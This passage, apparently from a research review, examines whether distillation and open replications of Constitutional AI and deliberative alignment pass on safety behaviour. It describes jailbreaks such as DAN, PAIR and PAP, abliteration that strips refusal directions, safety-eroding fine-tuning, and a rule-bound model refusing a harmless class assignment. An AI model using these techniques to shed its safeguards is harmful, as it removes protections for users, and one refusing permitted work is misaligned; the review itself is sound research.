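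The second proposed cause is that distillation magnifies the teacher's weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues cite o1-mini's 3.1 percent unsafe rate on MultiJail and earlier research on biased teachers, but they don't test the idea separately. A stronger teacher might not solve the problem. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) compares open teachers whose reasoning taught students to behave safely, and finds that the students' safety did not consistently increase with the teachers' size or capability.

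The third is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a narrow task erases what a model learned earlier. The paper describes it as the most significant of the three, and the lower math scores are consistent with it. But the students trained on simple refusals lost about as much math ability, with Llama at 61.5 percent and Qwen at 87.7 percent, and both became safer. Whatever lowered their math scores was therefore not enough to make them unsafe. Forgetting may have played a larger part for Gemma, which remained less safe than it was at the start.

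The experiment needed a control to show what o1-mini contributed. One control could train each student on its own refusals to the same prompts. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses such self-generated refusals to defend against jailbreaks. Another control could use harmless answers and no teacher.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, ran a comparison close to the second. They trained small instruction-tuned models, including the same Gemma-2-2B-IT, on about 15,000 ordinary instructions with reference answers. Some of the models also learned from the token probabilities of a teacher, a larger model in the same family. On SORRY-Bench, a test of harmful requests, Gemma's compliance rose from 16.0 percent to 51.4 percent with the teacher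 and 53.2 percent without it. On another test, HarmBench, Qwen2.5-3B's rose from 17.7 percent to 30.8 percent with the teacher and 31.9 percent without it.

For those two students, then, fine-tuning alone did about as much damage. Llama-3.2-3B's HarmBench rate, however, rose from 12.2 percent to 39.8 percent with the teacher but only to 22.5 percent without it. These figures come from training with the special markers that separate the user's words from the model's in a chat. When the researchers removed the markers from the training data, Gemma's SORRY-Bench rate after distillation was only 19.2 percent, though the model gained less in general usefulness.

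A failed attempt to copy refusals is therefore weak evidence that the API's outputs lack something essential. The project may have damaged the student's existing safety training. A lab could also deliberately make its model hard to copy. Zhan and colleagues tuned open teachers to keep their own performance while making students trained on them do badly at math, factual questions and instruction following. They didn't test refusals, and nothing in Zhang and colleagues' results suggests that OpenAI had done this to o1-mini.

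### What survives when the training data contains no refusals

Many distillation projects collect answers to ordinary questions without trying to copy safety behavior. Any refusals the student model gives must have come from its own earlier training or indirectly from those answers.

Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured the indirect route by weakening the teacher's refusal behavior. Chat models represent refusal partly as a direction in their internal activations, and subtracting that direction makes a model refuse less. They subtracted it at five strengths from Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They had the normal and weakened versions answer the same harmless prompts, drawn from a pool of 1,000, and trained a separate student on each set of answers. Each student had the same architecture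 as its teacher and its own safety training.

Their measure is the transfer ratio, the share of the teacher's lost safety that the student also loses:

τ = (student of weakened teacher − student of normal teacher) / (weakened teacher − normal teacher)

The ratio divides the student's increase in unsafe answers by the teacher's, with both tested on 100 jailbreak prompts. The most weakened Qwen teacher gave 92 unsafe answers, up from 4. Its student gave 60, compared with 6 for the normal teacher's student, so the ratio is 54/88, or 0.61. Llama's highest ratio was 0.32, excluding the mildest weakening, which changed the teacher too little for the ratio to mean much. Llama's students were almost unaffected until the teacher was badly weakened, giving only 5 unsafe answers even when the teacher gave 45.

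The students of the normal teachers matter more for the dispute about safeguards. They stayed nearly as safe as their teachers, giving 2 and 6 unsafe answers compared with the teachers' 1 and 4. But these students could already refuse before the experiment, so the result doesn't show that a student without safety training would have learned safe behavior from harmless answers. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, 2025) reports the opposite outcome for a student trained only on a medical model's harmless answers. That student gave unsafe responses to 86 percent of hostile prompts, compared with 66 percent for the teacher and 46 percent for the student before training.

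Konig and colleagues' method may also depend on the close match between teacher and student. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, published in *Nature* in 2026, students picked up their teachers' traits even from sequences of numbers. A research post from Anthropic reports that this hidden transfer is unreliable when teacher and student have different base models. An open-weight student of Claude or GPT would normally have a different base model from its teacher, so a project couldn't rely on this transfer.

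Ordinary text can pass some traits to a model from a different family. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-32B to differ in how readily they accepted a risk of harming people to achieve a business goal. These teachers answered the same science and reasoning questions, and student models were trained only on the correct answers. The training data contained no harmful requests or refusals. The students still differed sharply in a test of such business decisions. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B avoided harm in 51.5 percent of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and 28.1 percent after learning from the other. A second set of teachers, based on a Mistral model, had weaker and less consistent effects.

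Yet on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which test whether models refuse harmful requests, the choice of teacher had no consistent effect across students. This isn't surprising, since the two teachers themselves hardly differed on those tests. But "safety" can be too broad a word for what a student learns from its teacher, because the student may pick up some of the teacher's caution in making decisions while its refusals stay the same.

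A student model can also pick up unsafe behavior from data that looks clean. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that training students on filtered records of a teacher's work as an agent raised their rate of unsafe behavior by 34.3 percentage points in one setting. In another, the rate was 20.0 points higher than in a control, but results varied widely between training runs.

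Training a model on direct examples of a behavior seems to be much more dependable than expecting the behavior to transfer through other data. In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Arthur Conmy trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on answers from Qwen3.5-9B, which often denies documented facts about subjects censored in China. The student denied about 35 percent of these facts, up from 1 percent, even though a filter had removed the few training examples that touched on China. Conmy then added 660 questions about China to the 20,000 ordinary prompts. The rate rose to 48 percent when Qwen answered the new questions and fell to around 5 percent when a more honest model answered them. This small amount of data on the exact subject outweighed what the student had learned from the rest, which suggests that anyone trying to copy a closed model's refusals should collect examples of them.

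The form of the training data may matter too. Tang and Yen tried to repair some of their students with further safety training. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data raised one Granite student's compliance with harmful HarmBench requests from 9.0 to 64.5 percent, while direct preference optimization on matched prompts lowered it to 0.5 percent. The student or another open model can supply the rejected answers that preference optimization needs, so a distillation project could try this without collecting more data from the closed model.

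### Do a closed model's safeguards survive?

Anthropic's customer help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives the loss of safeguards as a reason for restricting training on Claude's outputs, saying that "models trained on Claude's Outputs won't have our safety measures". The company's February 2026 warning was less certain, calling the loss only likely. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says distilled coding models learned "little, if any" of their source models' safety training, but gives no data.

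Whether the unqualified claim is correct depends on what counts as a safety measure. A closed model's safeguards include both the refusals trained into its weights and the systems the company runs around it. Those systems can include classifiers that block dangerous requests or answers, as well as staff and software that look for misuse and close accounts. Distillation can't copy them. The student is a separate model on someone else's computer, so the lab can't see what people ask it. Anthropic lists this loss of visibility as a separate risk, and its argument on that point is sound.

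A student model can learn to imitate some of a filter's decisions. If a blocked request returns a refusal message and the project includes it in the training data, the student may refuse similar requests. But these refusals are only learned behavior, which the student's owner can weaken by further fine-tuning, sometimes unintentionally. Whoever runs the student could add an open classifier such as WildGuard, but that would be a new safeguard with its own standards.

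Anthropic's statement is too strong for trained refusals, because a deliberate attempt to copy them can pass on part of the behavior. Gudibande and colleagues' student models became less toxic by imitating ChatGPT, Tülu 3 became much safer with answers from OpenAI's models, and two of Zhang and colleagues' three student models improved when trained only on simple refusals. None of these models matched its teacher in every respect, and the evidence doesn't show that any learned the teacher's full policy.

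The statement fits better when a project collects only coding or reasoning answers, as the campaigns that Anthropic described mostly did. A base model trained on those answers has few refusals to learn from, and an instruction-tuned model may lose some of the refusals it already makes. This loss isn't inevitable, since the safety of Konig and colleagues' student models barely changed, but that safety probably came from the students' own earlier training.

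None of these experiments used Claude as the teacher. A direct test would require training a base model on Claude's refusals and comparing it with a control, but Anthropic's terms prohibit using Claude's outputs to train a general-purpose chatbot without permission.

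## Rebuilding Constitutional AI with open models

Constitutional AI is well suited to rebuilding because Anthropic published its principles and prompts along with the procedure. The paper describing it is dated December 15, 2022, and Anthropic's training has changed since then. The company now says it aligns Claude using synthetic documents based on its constitution, high-quality example answers, and reinforcement learning in varied settings. Open projects have mostly worked from the 2022 version, which has two stages.

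### The 2022 procedure

In the first stage, a model drafts, critiques and revises its answers in a loop. Bai and colleagues used a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. Each of the stage's sixteen principles is a pair of requests, one for the critique and one for the revision.

The same steps work on a harmless request. Suppose someone wants a short toast for a colleague who is retiring at 67, and the model's draft includes a joke that he hasn't been able to find the printer since he turned 60. Using one of the published principles, the model checks whether its answer is "insensitive, sexist, racist, or socially inappropriate". It writes a critique saying that the joke treats older people as incompetent, then revises the toast to tease him for labeling every shelf in the supply room instead. Only the request and the revised toast go into the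 training data.

Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of critique and revision on each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones changed little. The critiques were often inaccurate, even when the 52-billion-parameter model wrote them, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the drafts. Skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision worked about as well for large models but less well for small ones, which most of the rebuilds use.

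The researchers then fine-tuned a base model on the revisions from all four rounds, rather than fine-tuning the assistant that had written them. To keep the new model useful, they also trained it on two of the assistant's answers to each of 135,296 ordinary prompts.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to the same harmful prompt. A judge model, usually a base model, reads them as options A and B, along with a principle from a second list of sixteen. Its probabilities for "A" and "B" become the label. Suppose the judge compares two new toasts and gives 60 percent to A, 20 percent to B and the rest to other text. Rescaled to add up to one, the label is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Training then adjusts the scores r_A and r_B that a preference model gives the two toasts, in order to minimize

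−0.75 log σ(r_A − r_B) − 0.25 log σ(r_B − r_A)

where σ is the same function as in direct preference optimization. The loss is lowest when r_A exceeds r_B by log(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. If the label simply named A as the winner, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, and the preference model would learn to treat a mild preference as an overwhelming one. Bai and colleagues got much better results with the graded labels. When they let the judge reason before choosing, its probabilities came out close to 0 or 1, so they limited them to between 40 and 60 percent. This holds the gap in scores to about 0.4.

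The preference model learned from 182,831 of these AI comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so the method replaced human labels only for harm. Reinforcement learning then trained the first-stage model to write answers that the preference model scored highly.

Crowdworkers made more than 18,000 comparisons between the resulting models and others. At the same level of helpfulness, they found the models trained on AI feedback less harmful than those trained on human labels of harm. The new models were also "virtually never evasive" and explained their objections instead of giving a stock refusal. Overtrained models were harsh or added stock reassurances to most answers.

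The paper makes several claims that a rebuild can test separately: revision makes individual answers less harmful, fine-tuning on the revisions makes the model less harmful, AI comparisons and reinforcement learning improve it further, and the final model explains its refusals.

### What outsiders had to supply

The published principles and prompts cover the safety-specific part of the procedure. Anthropic also released the crowdworkers' harmful prompts, which several rebuilds use. Anthropic's models generated more than a million prompts across the two stages, but none of the rebuilds described here uses them.

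The most important missing part is the helpful-only assistant. A substitute must write a harmful draft when asked and be able to identify what is wrong with it. Open instruction-tuned models can follow these requests, but they may have safety behavior of their own. Some settings are also hard to transfer. The Constitutional AI paper sets the first-stage learning rate at half the pre-training rate and takes its reinforcement learning settings from an earlier Anthropic paper.

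The 2022 principles are also a research version, which Bai and colleagues say they chose in a "fairly ad hoc" way. Anthropic published the constitution for Claude itself in May 2023, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, which stresses that a constitution is an input to training rather than a description of the finished model's behavior. *Claude's Constitution* says Anthropic used the document in both stages. A rebuild that copies the 2022 principles exactly can therefore test the 2022 method, but there is no reason to expect it to produce a model that behaves like Claude.

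### Hugging Face's rebuild

The best-known attempt is Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024). In place of Anthropic's assistant, the team used Mistral-7B-Instruct, which followed instructions well and had few guardrails. The model answered prompts from Anthropic's public data, then critiqued and revised its answers using Anthropic's principles. The revisions sometimes opened with phrases such as "sure, here is a revised response", so the team added sample critiques and revisions to the prompt to show the right format. The team made its own samples because Anthropic's came from a very different model.

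This produced about 42,600 examples. The team used half for supervised fine-tuning of the base version of Mistral-7B and half for preference training. It also mixed in UltraChat, a large collection of ChatGPT-generated conversations. The model card for *mistral-7b-sft-constitutional-ai* lists a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 256 for the supervised fine-tuning.

The rebuild departs from the paper at almost every step:

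| Step | Anthropic's paper | Hugging Face's rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Model that drafts and revises | Helpful-only assistant, 52 billion parameters in the main runs | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
| Harmful prompts | 182,831, most of them model-written | About 42,600 from Anthropic's public data |
| Rounds of revision | Four | One |
| General training data | The assistant's own answers | UltraChat, written by ChatGPT |
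| Preference pairs on harm | Two new answers from the fine-tuned model | The first draft and its revision |
| Choice of the better answer | A judge model, under a principle | Always the revision |
| Preferences on helpfulness | Human comparisons | UltraFeedback, scored by GPT-4 |
| Final training | Preference model and reinforcement learning | Direct preference optimization |

Losing the judge probably changes the method more than losing reinforcement learning. Hugging Face shows that Mistral sometimes failed to detect that its draft broke a principle. The "preferred" answer can then be as harmful as the rejected one, and nothing in the pipeline catches the mistake. The pairs also teach something different. Anthropic's judge compared two answers from a model already trained on revisions, and some of its principles were to avoid preachy or overreactive answers. When the choice is instead between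 complying and declining, the student mainly learns to decline.

The team measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 two-part questions on a scale of 1 to 10. Adding 15 percent of the new data to UltraChat raised the fine-tuned model's score from about 6.25 to 6.38, and adding more raised it further. The post equates that 15 percent with about 32,000 examples, which doesn't fit its own total of 21,300 for this stage. The team also found no significant loss of helpfulness after preference training, whereas Anthropic's method had reduced it somewhat. The team suspects that the gain came from Mistral-7B-Instruct's general skill carrying over into the revisions. If so, this part of the result is due more to the stand-in model than to the method.

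To test safety, the team gave both models ten harmful prompts held out of training, including one about how to keep tabs on a spouse. The new model avoided undesirable content on all ten, compared with five for a baseline trained without the constitutional data. When the team added a jailbreak called DAN ("Do Anything Now"), which tells the model to play a character with no rules, the new model resisted it on five prompts and the baseline on one.

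Ten prompts are very few, and they came from the same source as the training data. The post's heading, "Vibes based evaluation", is a fair description. The gap without a jailbreak is large enough to suggest a real effect, but five against one could be luck. The results also don't show that the second stage, preference training, had any effect, because the model scored the same before and after it.

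A variation on the experiment gives better evidence that the written principles matter. The team changed two of the revision requests so that Mistral would refuse harmful prompts with sarcasm or humor, in the style of xAI's chatbot Grok. The fine-tuned model learned the style and still avoided undesirable content on nine of the ten prompts. The drafting model and the source of prompts were the same, so the new wording is the most likely cause of the change in style. Preference training raised the score to ten but made the model too snarky, and the team recommended the version without it.

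Hugging Face tested whether an open model could revise its own harmful answers and whether training on the revisions would make another model safer. Both worked on a small scale. Hugging Face didn't test the judge, the preference model or reinforcement learning, or measure whether the model's refusals were evasive. The safety answers came from an open model, but the project also used text from ChatGPT and scores from GPT-4, so it was not purely a rebuild of the method.

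A tutorial in NVIDIA's NeMo documentation stays closer to the paper. Mistral-7B-Instruct writes the revisions, and the open-weight Mixtral-8x7B judges pairs of new answers. The pipeline combines these judgments with Anthropic's public human comparisons of helpfulness, trains a separate preference model, and runs reinforcement learning. The tutorial shows that the paper was detailed enough for outsiders to code the whole procedure. It includes commands for every step but no results, so it doesn't show whether the code produces a safer model.

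### Can a small model criticize itself?

All of this depends on the drafting model's ability to recognize harm in its own answers. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Tan, 2025) tested that step alone, without training on the revisions, in four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

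All four models normally refuse many harmful requests, which would have left little to criticize. The researchers therefore first removed most of this behavior by suppressing each model's refusal direction, a step known as "abliteration". Each model then answered 90 harmful prompts from HarmBench, criticized its answers and rewrote them.

The two Llama-based models improved most. The reasoning version eliminated harmful content in several of the six categories, and its results varied less. Gemma and Qwen improved little because they often failed to identify harmful drafts. Some critiques included suggestions for making a harmful answer more effective. The ordinary Llama model often identified the problem, but then added a warning to the dangerous instructions instead of removing them.

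Abliteration damaged the models unequally, so the results don't establish that self-critique suits Llama and not the others. On a test of everyday moral judgments, Qwen's score fell from 73.7 to 53.7 percent, barely better than guessing, while Llama's fell only from 60.2 to 59.4 percent. Qwen had begun to answer "no" almost every time it was asked whether something was wrong. Preparing Qwen for the experiment this way may therefore have destroyed the ability that the experiment measured. A model that never had safety training might criticize itself better than an abliterated one.

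After abliteration, Qwen could still recognize harm when it had options to choose from. It scored 82.1 percent on multiple-choice questions about illegal activities, down from 89.8 percent. The second stage of Constitutional AI also presents its comparisons as multiple-choice questions, so a model that writes poor critiques might still make a usable judge, though Chacón Menke and Tan didn't test this.

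They also changed Anthropic's wording. Their prompts tell the model to recommend refusing if necessary and to decline politely if the question itself is harmful, whereas most of Anthropic's only ask it to remove the harmful content. Even with this extra help, two of the four models did poorly. The experiment is evidence on whether models can remove harm from their own answers, but it doesn't show whether training a model on such revisions would make it safer.

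Later work suggests that the measured effect of self-revision also depends on which model grades it. *Statutory AI* (2026) ran four rounds of critique and revision, again without training, as a baseline for a method that uses legal rules. In the worst of its three settings, GPT-5 rated 29.5 percent of the revised answers as still vulnerable, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 42.8 percent as vulnerable. In the other two settings, the figures were about 15 percent for GPT-5 and about 19 percent for Gemini.

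### A Llama model that couldn't stop saying goodbye

In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Xue Zhang (2025) carried out both stages of the procedure with Llama 3-8B. Zhang first trained the base model to hold a conversation, using a set of instructions with answers from GPT-4 called Alpaca-GPT4. The model then drafted, criticized and revised answers to harmful prompts from Anthropic's public data, again using Anthropic's principles. Zhang used 10,000 of the resulting conversations for fine-tuning and another 1,000 for testing.

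For the second stage, the fine-tuned model answered each harmful prompt twice and GPT-4o chose the less harmful answer. Zhang dropped the cases where GPT-4o couldn't choose, about 3 percent of the total. The remaining data included about 5,000 pairs for direct preference optimization. The comparisons were between new answers, as in Anthropic's paper, but a closed model from another lab made them.

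The model became safer and less useful. On HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, attacks succeeded 42 percent of the time, down from 71 percent. The abstract reports this as a 40.8 percent reduction but mistakenly attributes it to MT-Bench. The MT-Bench score fell from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of that loss came from the follow-up questions, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28. On the opening questions it fell only from 6.84 to 6.63.

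The final model also showed signs of model collapse, a decline that can occur when a model trains on model-generated text. In some answers it wished the user a great day, offered further help, and then kept repeating variations of these lines. Zhang traced the repetition to the first stage, where many of the revisions contained strings of repeated emojis. The model learned this pattern and extended it to whole sentences.

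Zhang blames the model's size, arguing that Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model was robust enough to avoid the problem and that self-improvement is an emergent property, one that appears only in larger models. The experiment can't establish this because it tested only one model size. The model Hugging Face trained was slightly smaller, with 7 billion parameters, and the team reported no such collapse. Hugging Face's revisions came from a finished chat model and made up only part of the fine-tuning data. Poor revisions that were neither filtered nor mixed with other data explain Zhang's result at least as well as size does.

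Zhang tested the bad-data explanation in a follow-up student project, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*. GPT-4o-mini removed emojis, repeated sentences and cut-off endings from about 22,000 responses, with instructions not to change whether an answer refused or complied. It cleaned the revisions before fine-tuning and the paired answers before GPT-4o judged them. Training then ran smoothly, and by the end the model favored the chosen answer in 67.6 percent of pairs.

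But smooth training doesn't show that the problem is gone. The original collapse appeared in the finished model's output, and the follow-up doesn't report a count of repeated endings or new safety and helpfulness scores, although Zhang had built the tools to measure all three. The remedy also uses a closed model to help produce the target responses.

The first experiment tests the two stages together more fully than any other published work covered here, and it supports the claim that they reduce harmful answers. Zhang reports no scores for the model after the first stage alone, so the experiment doesn't show how much each stage contributed. It also doesn't test whether an open model could have replaced GPT-4o.

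### Starting from a true base model

In each of these projects, standards of good behavior learned by another model could have affected the result. Thinking Machines, which runs the Tinker fine-tuning service, identifies this as a general problem in its call for projects, *Tinker*. If an instruction-tuned model writes the critiques and revisions, it is hard to separate the constitution's effect from that of the model interpreting it. The company suggested running Constitutional AI with and without instruction-tuned models.

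An earlier project tried to do without an existing assistant. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) presents Dromedary, a model trained using sixteen written principles and very little human annotation. The project used a different method from Constitutional AI and left that method's self-critique and reinforcement learning for future work.

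The developer bledden took up the company's suggestion and described the outcome in an informal blog post, *Constitutional AI from Base Models*. Starting from the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, bledden used six human-written answers to teach it to respond to requests. The model then answered 42 prompts and revised each answer four times under 18 principles. Finally, bledden used direct preference optimization to train it to prefer the revisions to the original answers. Like Hugging Face's rebuild, this one left out the judge, and it also skipped fine-tuning on the revisions.

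The whole pipeline ran, but it barely changed the model's safety. Across ten runs of 24 test prompts, each with a different random seed, 88.75 percent of jailbreaks succeeded before the constitutional stage and 87.92 percent after it, which is two fewer out of 240. Average helpfulness on ten harmless prompts fell from 4.94 to 4.90 out of 5.

bledden attributes this to the 42 preference pairs, a number chosen to keep costs down while fixing bugs. There were plenty of bugs, and they used up half the computing budget. The first harmful prompts were so direct that the base model refused them without any training, which left no room for improvement. The judge that scored the results produced formatting markers instead of scores because the code sent it prompts in the wrong format. The service also didn't keep the trained weights permanently, so the developer had to add a way to export them for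 comparison.

An earlier run, before all the fixes, showed a 50.3 percent improvement in resistance to attack, with a range of 4 to 71 percent across its eight seeds. A researcher who stopped there, or who ran only one lucky seed, could have reported a success.

The post concludes that supervised fine-tuning "does the heavy lifting" when data is scarce. Its figures don't support that for safety, since nearly nine in ten jailbreaks still worked after the supervised stage. The post also concludes that Constitutional AI makes models less flexible in style, because the trained model scored 2.28 out of 5 for following style instructions while an instruction-tuned model scored 5. But a small model given six example answers could easily be bad at following instructions for other reasons.

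More data would be affordable. bledden puts the cost of the run with 42 pairs at about $24 and gives these estimates for larger ones:

| Preference pairs | Estimated cost | bledden's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50–60 | Minimum viable |
| 10,000 | $500–600 | Reasonable replication |
| 161,000 | Over $8,000 | Full scale |

The last row is meant to match Anthropic's experiment, but Anthropic's paper reports 182,831 AI comparisons, which would cost around $9,000 at the same rate of about five cents a pair. These prices are for a 3-billion-parameter model and don't include debugging time. Also, 10,000 pairs may not be enough, since a model this small might write revisions too poor to learn from, however many there were.

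The experiment showed that the revision loop can run from a base model with almost no human examples. It was too small to show whether the principles alone can make such a model safe. It also lacked the comparison Thinking Machines had proposed, in which an instruction-tuned model writes the revisions and everything else stays the same.

More recent experiments with constitutions have tended to use a closed model. *Constitutional midtraining content presence drives alignment* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write documents about constitutional principles, then trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on them. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b wrote the target responses, but Claude models wrote the questions and the documents describing the constitution, and another Claude model judged the answers during reinforcement learning. Both approaches can teach a model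 about a constitution, but they rely on Claude's interpretation of it.

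## Rebuilding deliberative alignment without OpenAI's reasoning traces

The 2022 version of Constitutional AI trains the final model on revised answers without including the constitution's principles, so the model has to infer them. OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from December 2024, instead teaches a reasoning model the rules themselves. Outside groups soon tried the idea on open models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes two training datasets, SafeChain and STAR-1, as following a similar strategy. Because OpenAI hides its models' reasoning traces, these groups had to get traces elsewhere.

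### How the method works

OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. The method also needs prompts sorted by safety category and written rules for each category.

In an invented example from the privacy category, a woman asks how to get into the locked phone of her mother, who died last week. The pipeline puts the privacy rules in the system prompt, the instructions that a model reads before the user's message. The model then works out how the rules apply. It might reason that they forbid breaking into someone else's device, but that a daughter may have a legal right to her mother's photos and that phone makers have a process for such cases. It then explains that process without offering a way around the lock.

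A judge model, which also has the rules, scores the example, and the pipeline discards low-scoring examples. The pipeline also deletes the rules from the prompt, leaving the woman's question, a reasoning trace that refers to the privacy rules, and the answer. OpenAI then fine-tunes the model on many such examples. To reproduce the trace from the question alone, the model has to learn what the rules require. Researchers call this context distillation, because training moves information from the prompt into the model's weights.

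The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model answers more prompts without being given the rules, the judge is given the rules and scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

In this procedure, OpenAI trains a model on traces that the same model wrote. Several of the outside projects differ in an important way, because they use a separate teacher model to write the traces.

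### Why outsiders can't copy the traces

The abridged trace in OpenAI's announcement comes from its o1 model. The user asks, in a simple letter-substitution cipher, for an untraceable payment method for his porn site so that the police can't find him. The model decodes the message, checks it against the policy on illegal behavior, identifies the cipher as a trick and declines. Its answer is a one-sentence apology that includes none of this reasoning.

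A customer using the API would receive only the apology. A project could collect thousands of such answers and train a student model on them, as Zhang and colleagues did with o1-mini, but the student would learn when to decline without learning the reasoning. In deliberative alignment, the target response includes the trace, which often makes up most of it because o1 can write "a long chain of thought" before responding (OpenAI, *o1 system card*, 2024). The API therefore doesn't supply the text needed for a direct copy.

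The other missing parts are easier to replace. OpenAI keeps its full internal policies private, but it publishes usage policies and the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Public datasets contain many harmful prompts, and an open-weight model can serve as the judge. Nobody outside the company can compare these replacements with the originals, so it is unclear whether they are good enough.

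### STAR-1's thousand examples

*STAR-1*, from researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, Google and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, is the best-known attempt to fill the gaps. The researchers gathered 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates and near-duplicates, which left 40,961. They wrote eight policies based on AI labs' public usage policies, each with an objective and a set of rules and responses.

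GPT-4o sorted the requests into the policies' categories. DeepSeek-R1 then read each request with the matching policy and wrote a trace and an answer. GPT-4o scored every result from 1 to 10 on three criteria: whether the trace and answer were safe, whether the trace applied only relevant rules, and whether the reasoning was sound and matched the answer. Only 2,368 examples scored 10 on all three. The researchers cut these to 1,000 by repeatedly removing examples from the most overrepresented sources and categories.

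The students were five models that DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on R1's reasoning. They reason well but often comply with harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned all of each student's weights for five passes through the data, which took 45 minutes on eight GPUs for the 8-billion-parameter student. The safety column gives the average share of safe responses on four tests, as judged by Meta's open Llama Guard. The reasoning column gives the average score on five tests of math, coding and knowledge.

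| Student | Safety before | Safety after | Safety after training on answers only | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8% | 90.3% | 54.1% | 44.2% | 43.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4% | 93.3% | 79.2% | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| Llama 8B | 55.7% | 94.6% | 89.5% | 56.3% | 55.2% |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5% | 95.6% | Not tested | 70.2% | 68.8% |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4% | 96.1% | Not tested | 74.8% | 76.1% |

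Safety scores rose by an average of 40 points, while reasoning scores fell by about one. The 32-billion-parameter student also scored higher on safety than Alibaba's own instruction-tuned Qwen of the same size, which reached 88.0 percent.

The answers-only column suggests how much a project loses if it can't get traces. The researchers removed the reasoning from the same 1,000 examples and trained the students again. The smallest student scored 36 points lower on safety than it had with the full examples, but the 8-billion-parameter student scored only 5 points lower. Ordinary chat models, which don't write traces, scored higher when trained without them. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B reached 91.4 percent with the traces and 97.7 percent without them. Hidden traces are therefore a serious obstacle mainly for projects that want a small reasoning model. Projects that train an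 ordinary chat model may be better off without traces, at least on tests that reward refusal.

STAR-1 is a mixed case because it used GPT-4o's scores to select which of DeepSeek-R1's answers to keep. This selection appears to have mattered, since the two smallest Qwen students averaged about 12 points lower on safety when trained on 1,000 examples with middling scores. The students' safety therefore partly depends on a model from OpenAI, the lab whose method the project follows. An open model might have selected answers equally well, but the researchers didn't try one.

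The same experiment included SafeChain, whose 40,000 examples also have traces from DeepSeek-R1 but don't cite policies. The two students averaged 66.6 percent on safety when trained on 1,000 random SafeChain examples, compared with 80.0 percent on the middling STAR-1 examples and 91.8 percent on the best. *STAR-1* credits the policies for much of this gap. However, SafeChain also includes harmless prompts, so a random thousand contains fewer refusals than the STAR-1 sets, and the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from citing policies. Measuring that would require DeepSeek-R1 to answer the same requests with and without the policies.

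### Detailed rules or worked cases?

Jin and colleagues ran a comparison closer to that one and concluded that long lists of rules are a poor way to teach safety. In their example, an instructor wants students to attack a simple website hosted for the class. A model with a rule against writing cyberattacks would probably refuse to help, although the assignment is harmless. They compare such rules to statutes and propose adding the equivalent of precedents, worked cases that show how to treat particular requests.

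Their detailed specification covers twelve hazard categories and takes its structure from OpenAI's Model Spec, with objectives, rules, defaults and style guidelines. The alternative combines a few general instructions, such as to "reflect well on social norms and applicable law", with cases relevant to the category. The researchers tested each approach in the prompt and as a source of training data. For training, the student model generated its own reasoning traces, as in OpenAI's method.

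They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Deepthought-8B, an open reasoning model, with two automated jailbreaks. In PAIR, another model keeps rewriting a harmful request until it works. PAP rewrites the request using persuasion techniques. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Treatment | Llama, PAIR | Llama, PAP | Deepthought, PAIR | Deepthought, PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.4 | 19.4 | 84.0 | 48.7 |
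| Detailed rules in the prompt | 78.3 | 62.3 | 55.8 | 26.9 |
| Short rules and cases in the prompt | 72.2 | 55.6 | 48.4 | 19.8 |
| Fine-tuning on bare refusals | 37.1 | 9.0 | 51.4 | 6.1 |
| Fine-tuning on rule-based traces | 38.0 | 15.0 | 79.9 | 39.7 |
| Fine-tuning on case-based traces | 30.5 | 12.2 | 78.6 | 31.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with cases | 20.4 | 8.1 | 76.2 | 23.0 |

Prompting Llama to reason about safety made it much easier to jailbreak. In one example, Llama normally refuses a question about the methods of professional hitmen. With the detailed rules in its prompt, it reasons that the question breaks none of them and starts to answer. Deepthought, which already reasoned before answering, became safer with either prompt. The detailed rules also made every model less helpful with harmless requests.

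Cases did better than detailed rules in every column, but the experiment didn't test short rules alone, so the improvement may come from the shorter instructions rather than the cases. The case-based traces printed in the paper discuss general harm and legality, and none refers to a precedent.

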